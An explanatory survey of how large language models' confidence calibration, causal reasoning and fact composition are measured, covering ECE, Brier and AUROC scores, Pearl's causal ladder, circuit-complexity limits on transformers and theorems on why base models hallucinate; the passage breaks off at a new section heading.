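# Calibrated confidence, causal reasoning and composition in large language models: what the evidence shows

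## What calibrated confidence, causal reasoning and composition mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks, and people ask them legal, medical and technical questions, often with no quick way to check the answers. How far anyone should rely on those answers depends partly on three abilities that an accuracy score does not isolate. A model has calibrated confidence if its confidence in an answer matches how often such answers are right. Causal reasoning is working out what an action would bring about, as distinct from what usually occurs together. Composition is combining facts, which a model may fail to do even when it states each fact correctly on its own. Most of the vocabulary for these abilities is older than language models.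 The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of a set of probabilities, dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts.

### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network takes in all the text so far and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is therefore a product:

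$$P(\text{answer})=p(y_1 \mid x)\times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\times\dots\times p(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the answer's first token, $y_2$ its second and so on, and each factor depends on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has probability 0.45. Longer answers have lower probabilities just because they have more factors, so researchers often take the $T$-th root before comparing answers of different lengths. For the two-token answer, this is the square root of 0.45, or about 0.67.

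Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, often billions of numbers, which are set by training in stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually came next in existing text. Post-training adjusts them further, using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or tasks whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on post-training an open model, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on checkable tasks. For example, the model writes answers to a mathematics problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the update makes the rewarded answers more probable. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as a label $z$, which is 1 for a right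 answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer gets the same reward whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence, so this plain form of RLVR does not directly push stated confidence up or down.

The network has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. If the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, and later passes can build on earlier results. This can make a very large difference. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* reported that in its 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o combined facts successfully 92.8% of the time with written steps and 7.6% without them. Any claim that a model can or cannot combine facts should therefore state the conditions under which it was tested.

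### Confidence, and three ways to score it

Researchers measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from a probability the model states ("I am 80% sure"), or from behaviour such as hedging and declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that these measures are not interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and users usually see only the text.

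Calibration itself has an exact definition. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 should be right. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into $M$ confidence bands and compare the share of right answers in each band, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence there, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each band weighted by its share of the $N$ answers:

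$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $z_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-z_i)^2$$

AUROC, whose full name (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) explains little, looks only at order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

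$$\text{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is a coin flip, and at 1 every right answer outranks every wrong one.

Ten answers are enough to show how differently these measures behave. Suppose a model gives all ten at 80% confidence and six are right. There is only one band, with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0.20. Each right answer adds $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$, which makes a score of $(6\times0.04+4\times0.64)/10=0.28$. Now let the model state 60% on all ten. ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to $(6\times0.16+4\times0.36)/10=0.24$. AUROC is 0.5 both times, because every right answer ties with every wrong one. A user who wants to know which four answers to throw away has gained nothing from the improvement. Two further patterns on the same ten answers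 fill in the picture:

| Stated confidence (six of ten answers right) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% on the six right, 90% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Accuracy is 60% in every row. The bottom row has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, yet a confidence threshold of 95% would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can improve in calibration, accuracy or the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones while staying the same or getting worse in another.

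The Brier score mixes these properties together, which is both its strength and a reason to read it with care. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. With the answers grouped by stated confidence, and $\bar{a}$ for overall accuracy, the split is

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2-\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\bar{a})^2+\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$$

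The first term measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, lowers the score when confidence levels separate easy questions from hard ones, and the third depends only on accuracy. Stating 80% on all ten answers gives $0.04-0+0.24=0.28$, while the mix of 80% and 40% gives $0-0.04+0.24=0.20$. Because the third term changes with accuracy, a stronger model can get a better Brier score even if its confidence is no better at indicating which answers are wrong. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score only by giving the true probabilities. A model can bring ECE to zero just by stating its average accuracy on every question.

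*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the definition of calibration to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1982, and the distinction between calibration and refinement to Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg in 1983. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, did not differ significantly, yet a signal from behavioural consensus had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal. Poor separation between right and wrong answers makes even a well-calibrated signal less useful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) works through a case in which using such a signal to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% requires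 the model to discard more than half of its valid answers.

Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on where the analyst draws the bands. Guo and colleagues used bands of equal width. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) instead puts equal numbers of answers in each band, because equal widths bias the estimate when samples are small or confidence values bunch together. Language models' confidence values usually do bunch together. For example, in three open models that Wang and colleagues sampled on mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

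Developers seldom publish any of these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did. The evidence on commercial models therefore comes largely from outsiders, who often cannot see token probabilities and have to rely on the text the model writes.

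Low confidence can also be correct for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance events or from ambiguous questions with several good answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no further data would justify a better forecast than 50% for heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that is used in a language with little available text. All three scores treat the two kinds alike, so a model that gives 50% for a coin toss and 50% for a historical date it has half learned can look equally good on both, though a reference book would settle only the date. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) objects that this split is too crude for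 language models, where variation in the prompt and in token sampling adds uncertainty of its own. That seems right for measurement, but the split is still enough to tell whether looking something up could help.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Probabilities of this kind describe what goes with what. Questions about causes ask for more, and the standard way of saying how much more comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels, which he also calls the ladder of causation:

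| Level | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

The counterfactual expression is the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that in fact $X$ was $x'$ and $Y$ was $y'$. The level of intervention introduces the do-operator, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) define through mechanisms in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. A causal model has a rule for each variable that sets its value from other variables and background chance. To compute $P(y \mid do(x))$, one replaces the rule for $X$ with the constant $x$, keeps every other rule and recomputes $Y$.

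Their dice game shows how observing a value differs from setting it. A player rolls two dice, where $X$ is the sum and $Y$ is the difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show one, so $P(Y=0 \mid X=2)=1$. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the dice don't change, so $P(Y=0 \mid do(X=2))$ stays at 1/6.

The same difference can reverse a conclusion in medicine. Suppose half of 200 patients have severe cases and half have mild ones. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe patients recover 50% of the time with treatment and 40% without it. Mild patients recover 90% of the time with treatment and 80% without it.

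| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 recover (50%) | 8 of 20 recover (40%) |
| Mild | 18 of 20 recover (90%) | 64 of 80 recover (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 recover (58%) | 72 of 100 recover (72%) |

Treatment helps in both groups, by ten points each time, and still the treated patients do worse overall. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and of outcome: it makes doctors more likely to treat and patients less likely to recover. To find the effect of treating, one weights each group by its share of all patients rather than by its share of the treated. Pearl writes this adjustment, with $Z$ for the confounder, as

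$$P(Y \mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

If everyone were treated, $0.5\times0.5+0.9\times0.5=70\%$ would recover. If nobody were treated, $0.4\times0.5+0.8\times0.5=60\%$ would recover. The misleading 58% uses the same recovery rates for treated patients, 0.5 and 0.9, but weights them by 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of severe and mild cases among the patients doctors chose to treat.

A harmful drug can also look helpful in observational data. In a hypothetical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of people who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, but giving it to everyone would lower survival from 40% to 25%. The drug looks helpful because doctors prescribe it for a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease.

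The table of 200 patients does not show that severity is the only confounder. Pearl states that in a three-variable problem like this one, the data cannot test the assumptions, and the estimate depends entirely on them. A test question that names the confounder and supplies the rates mostly tests arithmetic. The task is much closer to a researcher's when the model has to notice for itself that doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients.

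Answering a counterfactual question can require more information than even a perfect experiment provides. Suppose a severely ill patient took the treatment and recovered, and we want to know whether the same patient would have recovered without it. If 40% of such patients recover either way, another 10% recover only with treatment and the rest never recover, the probability is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. If instead 50% recover only with treatment, 40% only without it and 10% never, the probability is zero. A trial would find the same recovery rates in both scenarios, 50% with treatment and 40% without, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how the treatment works.

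### Composition and the compositionality gap

Composition means combining facts or steps that are each available separately into an answer that needs all of them. The simplest test is a two-hop question, such as "In what year was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" Answering it requires combining the fact that John Boyne wrote the book with the fact that he was born in 1971. The example comes from the test set of Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* They write such a task as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ maps the book to its author and $g$ maps the author to his birth year.

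They credit Ofir Press and colleagues (2022) with documenting what is now the standard measure, in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The compositionality gap is the share of failures on the combined question among cases where the model gets every part right:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{parts all right, combined answer wrong}}{\text{parts all right}}$$

If a model answers both single questions correctly for 60 books out of 100 and misses the combined question for 24 of those 60, its gap is 40%. The other 40 books are excluded because a failure there could mean that the model is missing a fact. The gap is more informative than raw accuracy on two-hop questions because a model that learns many new facts will get more of those questions right even if its gap stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) reports that Press and colleagues found the gap did not shrink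 as models grew.

The measure can make the composition gap look larger or smaller than it is. One correct answer does not show that a model reliably knows a fact, so *Composition Collapse* (2026) counts a case only if the model answers each part consistently across several paraphrases, and treats the remaining failures as an upper bound on true composition failure. Marking errors also inflate the gap. On mathematics problems, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) had a second model review the apparent composition failures and traced 22–29% of them to the automatic grader or the answer format. Most of the gap remains without those cases, but they matter when two models differ by only a few points. The gap can also look too small, because a model can answer a combined question correctly without combining facts if the book's title and the year 1971 often appear close together in its training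 text.

### Telling architecture, training and scale apart

When a model falls short on any of these measures, the cause may be its network design, its training, or its size. Each explanation would lead to different predictions, at least in principle.

A limit of architecture, in the strict sense, means that no setting of the weights would let a network of a given depth and design do the task. Only a proof can fully establish such a limit. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes these limits as independent of the training data and procedure. More training examples would therefore not help, but adding layers or letting the model write out its steps might.

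With a limit of training, suitable weights exist but training fails to find them. *Mind The Gap* (2025) calls this a gap between expressivity and trainability. Composition may well be an example. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) observes that transformers, the network design behind current language models, can express composed functions surprisingly easily but have repeatedly proved hard to train to do so. Researchers can test for a limit of training by keeping the network and changing the data or the reward. If pretraining on different text closes the gap, as the title of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) suggests, the design was not the obstacle. Similarly, if calibration gets worse during post-training, the network's design cannot be the cause, because it stays the same.

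If a failure is due to limited scale, the gap should shrink steadily as models get larger within a family that shares a design and a training recipe. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap for composition in Meta's Llama 3 models shrinks and then levels off, which is evidence against scale as the full explanation. These comparisons seldom isolate scale, because larger models usually have more layers, which changes what they can compute in a single pass, and are often trained on more text.

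When a model fails to combine facts it has learned, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is its architecture or its training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and some two-hop combinations of them. It learned to answer new combinations, but only if the second fact had already served as a second step in training. If the model had seen that fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued. Performance on the failed combinations improved substantially when the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, presented in the network's internal format and with no two-hop examples. The eight layers could therefore hold a better solution than ordinary training had found. But ordinary training did find a solution that generalized to all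 the combinations when the researchers changed the architecture so that the upper and lower four layers shared one set of weights and the network ran twice.

Even when an architecture can represent a good solution, it can therefore make that solution easier or harder for training to find. A repair that works is sufficient, but other repairs may work too. Proofs about what a network can express do not settle how easily training finds a solution. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) says these proofs depend on resources including depth, width, numerical precision and input length, and names the link between such results and the behaviour of trained models as a central open problem.

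## What mathematical results say about network depth, training objectives and text as data

Several theorems are meant to show that failures of composition, calibration and causal reasoning follow from features that nearly all current language models share: a fixed number of layers, training based on next-token prediction, and text as training data. The proofs are sound, but some of their assumptions are far from true of any model in use.

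### What one pass can combine

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates it in every layer. Tokens exchange information mostly through attention, in which each token receives a weighted average of values from itself and the tokens before it. A layer does this for all tokens at once, so if layer 3 identifies John's mother, a lookup that depends on her name can't begin before layer 4. In a single pass through $L$ layers, information can move between tokens at most $L$ times.

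*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) made this intuition exact for one layer. The paper uses a prompt that lists the mother of each of $n$ people, then the profession of each of $n$ women, and ends with the question of what John's mother's profession is. It turns the task into a problem about three people. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier knows that the question is about John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other.

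Grace only has to tell Xavier who John's mother is. Faye doesn't know which woman matters, so her message has to cover her entire list. If there are also $n$ possible professions, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and it takes $n\log_2 n$ bits to say which one she has. If she sends fewer bits, at least two lists lead to the same message. Those lists differ on some woman's profession, and if that woman is John's mother, Xavier cannot know the answer.

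An attention layer is in Xavier's position. At the token "John", each attention head (one of several units that compute such averages in parallel) outputs a ratio of two sums over the prompt. Faye's tokens contribute $d$ numbers to the top of the ratio and one number to the bottom. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, everything the layer passes on from her list fits into $H(d+1)p$ bits. The layer must therefore sometimes fail if

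$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$$

For a hypothetical layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048 bits, and the inequality holds once the lists exceed about 5,300 entries. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate, $R/(3n\log_2 n)$, where $R$ is the shortfall in bits. With 10,000 entries, this layer would get at least about 17% of random questions wrong. The minimum stays below one third however long the lists become.

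The proof has less to do with composition than the example suggests. Peng and colleagues remark that the mothers hardly matter, because the proof sets no limit on Grace's help. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. Within one layer, that token collects its summary of the list before it has received the name. A second layer removes this particular obstacle, since the first can fetch the name and the second can use it. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) applies the same communication argument to a single layer of a state-space model, an alternative design that carries a running summary through the text, so the obstacle is not specific to attention.

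Real models have dozens of layers, so the one-layer result says little about them directly. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to any fixed number of layers. In their task the prompt supplies $L$ functions and a query $w_1,\dots,w_L$, and each function needs the previous function's result:

$$i_1=f_1(w_1),\quad i_2=f_2(w_2,i_1),\quad \dots,\quad i_L=f_L(w_L,i_{L-1})$$

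The prompt gives the functions in reverse, starting with the one needed last. In a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the computation at the tokens that describe $f_L$ cannot depend on which of their entries will be needed. Chen and colleagues proved that $L$ layers are not enough for this task unless the network's width grows as a power of the prompt length. With $L+1$ layers, a very small network is enough. An encoder, in which every token can use information from every other, needs only about $\log L$ layers.

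This is the first such proof for more than one layer that does not rely on an unproved conjecture. However, the theorem applies only if $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is now the length of the prompt, so the prompt must have at least $(Hdp)^{16^L}$ tokens. For the hypothetical layer above, $Hdp$ is 65,536, and the shortest prompt covered would have about $10^{77}$ tokens. With two such layers, the minimum number of tokens has more than a thousand digits. The theorem establishes that an extra layer can make an enormous difference, but it cannot show whether a given commercial model has too few layers.

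### Circuit classes and the conjectures behind them

Another line of work limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass by comparing it to a class of circuits called TC0. These circuits are built from threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least (or at most) some number of its inputs are 1. As inputs get longer, the number of gates can grow polynomially, but the circuit's depth stays constant. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer in which every intermediate value has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the prompt length. They also assume that the parts of each layer that process one token at a time need little memory. Both assumptions seem mild, and the first even lets precision grow with prompt length, whereas real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC0*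 (2024) proves the same limit for precisions far beyond anything practical.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. Transformers are efficient to train because a layer can process all tokens at once, but a computation that finishes in a constant number of parallel rounds is shallow. They speculate that any design this easy to parallelise will have a similar limit. They also mention that the restriction might help by narrowing what training has to search through, though they have no evidence for this.

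To show that a single pass cannot solve some interesting problem, one must show that the problem lies outside the upper bound, and the proofs here rely on conjectures. Peng and colleagues used a slightly looser bound, the class L of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The table lists problems that a single pass cannot solve on all large inputs if the conjecture given for each is true.

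| Problem | Conjecture it needs | What the larger class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Following five objects through a long series of rearrangements | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Circuits of simple gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length |
| Whether a chain of allowed steps leads from a start to a goal | L ≠ NL | Problems solvable in logarithmic memory with the help of lucky guesses |
| Evaluating a circuit, or checking rules of the form "if A and B, then C" | L ≠ P | Problems solvable in polynomial time |
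| Satisfying an arbitrary logical formula | TC0 ≠ NP | Problems whose solutions are quick to check |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | TC0 ≠ #P | Counting the solutions to NP problems |

The top row is closest to composition. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) describes the separation between TC0 and NC1 as widely believed but unproved, and gives composition in certain groups as a candidate for separating them. The classic case is composing rearrangements of five objects.

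As far as the published results show, all the conjectures in the table are still open, even though AI systems settled an unusually large number of open problems in the autumn. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, catalogued 40 families of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by October 7, and none of them separates the classes in those conjectures. One result, L = RL = BPL, means that random choices add no power to computation with logarithmic memory. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Complexity and Lean*, report that OpenAI followed it with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Whether L differs from NL or from P is still unknown. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, added that nothing in the release brought a resolution of P versus NP any closer.

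The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not change the bottom row, even though they are about the permanent. Anthropic's version shows that computing the permanent of an $n\times n$ matrix by additions and multiplications takes at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations, which is more than any polynomial. This bound applies to algebraic circuits, which treat numbers or other field elements as single units and cannot inspect their individual bits, as threshold circuits can. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *VP ≠ VNP* that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result neither implies the corresponding separation for ordinary circuits nor supplies a technique for proving it.

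Most experts believe such conjectures, but that became a weaker reason to trust them during the year, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to satisfy logical formulas. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. His confidence is still high, and the separations in the table are different statements from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But anyone who cites them to argue that transformers "cannot" do something should say that they are conjectures.

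The circuit results are also asymptotic. They show that a single pass must fail on large enough inputs, but not how large those inputs must be, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may handle the same problems easily when inputs are short. In practice, developers train a bigger network rather than keep the same one until prompts become too long for it. Computational Complexity (2025), the blog of Fortnow and Gasarch, similarly calls TC0 a rough theoretical model for neural networks, whose weights change as larger circuits are trained.

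### How many written steps lift the limit

These results all concern a single pass through the model. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their setup excludes models that condition on their own earlier output. A model does this when it writes out its reasoning.

Chen and colleagues proved that a single layer can compute the chain of functions that $L$ layers cannot compute without written steps, if the model can write $L$ intermediate results. In the question about John, the network would write the mother's name first and then look up her profession. Peng and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of written steps a single layer needs to apply a function repeatedly to its own output. The bound grows as $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$, where $n$ is the size of the function's domain. The chain in the proof has a length proportional to the same quantity, so the layer needs roughly one written step per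 application. With the constants in the proof, the bound is informative only for enormous domains, because the chain for the hypothetical layer would not reach one application until $n$ passed about 650 million.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ is not enough to take a model beyond TC0. With so few steps, the model could have written only polynomially many texts. If each step is a single bit and there are $2\log_2 n$ of them, there are $n^2$ possible texts, or about a million for an input of 1,000 symbols. A circuit can include a separate part for each text, check them all in parallel, and accept if any text is a valid record of the model's steps and ends in acceptance. This adds only two levels of gates. The comparison is less convincing for a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, where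 the same number of steps allows around $n^{33}$ texts. That number is still polynomial, but the circuit would be too large to build.

Transformers can solve more problems when they write out more intermediate steps. In a 2023 follow-up, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose number of steps grows in proportion to the input length can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, under slightly idealised assumptions about how the network rescales its numbers. Tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements is one such problem, which the model can solve by writing down the current order after each move. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

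| Written steps, for input length $n$ | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

As with any proof about expressivity, training may never find the weights in question, and the model may not write the useful steps when asked a question. These results also don't explain why real models fail two-hop questions, although people sometimes cite them for that. The questions that GPT-4o mostly failed without written steps needed only two links. Peng and colleagues note that their complexity results begin to apply only when the depth of a task exceeds the logarithm of the prompt length, or about ten for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Their communication argument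 also concerns facts listed in the prompt, whereas a two-hop test usually asks about facts stored in the weights. A network with dozens of layers has room for two lookups in sequence, so if it still fails, the reason probably involves where training stored the facts.

### Why a calibrated base model produces false facts

A separate group of theorems starts from the training objective and assumes nothing about layers or attention. These theorems concern base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2023) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A model that has not seen such a fact cannot infer it from its training text.

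Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of this kind, and 200 of them report a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. How often will the next statement, from the same source, report something new? Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple estimate for problems of this type: the share of statements whose fact has appeared exactly once. Here that is 20%. A model that matches the distribution of the text must therefore spend about 20% of its probability on facts it has never seen. It has no way of telling the true ones from other statements that sound just as plausible, and there are far more false lunches than true ones. Nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. In general, with high probability,

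$$\text{rate of false facts} \;\ge\; \text{share seen exactly once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}$$

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by a wider margin. The proof also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely to be true than the others.

"Calibration" here compares how often the model generates statements with how often they occur in the source, which differs from its usual meaning in tests of question answering. The model could still give a well-calibrated answer, such as 1%, when asked how sure it is of a claim about a person's lunch. A model that only repeated statements from its training text would produce no false facts of this kind, but it would be miscalibrated because it would give new statements no probability. The bound does not cover facts that appear many times or facts that follow rules,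 as in arithmetic, so errors about those need another explanation.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a more general argument. They compare writing a correct answer with the easier-looking task of recognising one. Take a mixture in which half the responses are valid and half are errors drawn evenly from a set $E$ of plausible ones, and let a program classify each response as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Their theorem, with $V$ for the set of valid responses, is

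$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{error rate when classifying} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\delta$, a weak form of miscalibration, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the responses above the threshold and their true total probability.

The proof bounds the program's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the program wrongly accepts has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so these errors' share of all errors is no larger than the probability that the model writes one of them. Valid responses that the program wrongly rejects are below the threshold. Their true probability exceeds the model's total probability for all responses below the threshold by at most $\delta$. That total includes the probability of errors below the threshold and of valid responses, which together account for at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding the two bounds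 gives the inequality, with a factor of 2 because errors and valid responses each make up half of the mixture. If the program is wrong 15% of the time, $|V|/|E|$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.02, the model must write errors at least 27% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If the responses above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss, and they expect training to make at least that simple a correction. They also carry over the earlier result about rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

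The theorem is consistent with a finished product that never makes things up. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple one that looks up questions in a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". Post-training can also teach a model to decline to answer. But the model still starts from a base that produces some false statements because it has learned the text distribution well. That leaves the question of why post-training hasn't removed them.

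### Why ordinary grading makes guessing pay

Kalai and colleagues propose that incentives are part of the answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining, even at $p=0.01$.

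Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It will score about 64 if it guesses and 60 if it admits what it doesn't know, so guessing ranks it higher on a leaderboard even though it also gives about 36 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave even partial credit for abstaining.

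They suggest subtracting points for errors and putting the rule into the instructions. With a penalty of $k$ points, an answer earns on average

$$p-k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p>k/(1+k)$. A test designer who wants the model to answer only above a confidence $t$ therefore sets

$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t=0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. At exactly 75% confidence, the expected gain from answering is 0.75 points and the expected loss is $3\times0.25=0.75$, so answering and abstaining are worth the same.

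| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, the guessing model in the example drops from 64 points to $64-3\times36=-44$, and the one that abstains keeps its 60.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not score stated confidence, but it does push the model towards guessing, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does. The penalty corrects this at only one threshold. When $t=0.75$, an answer is worth giving at either 76% or 99% confidence, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Training a model to state calibrated confidence requires a reward based on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and researchers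 have since trained models with rewards of that type.

The arithmetic is correct, but it establishes the best strategy on a test, not that benchmark scoring is the main reason current models guess. Developers also train on human preferences and on their own private tests, and people may like confident answers. A penalty also can't help a model that doesn't know when it is likely to be wrong. If the model is 90% confident on questions it gets right half the time, it will keep answering them at $t=0.75$ and lose an average of one point per question.

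### Whether text can teach causes

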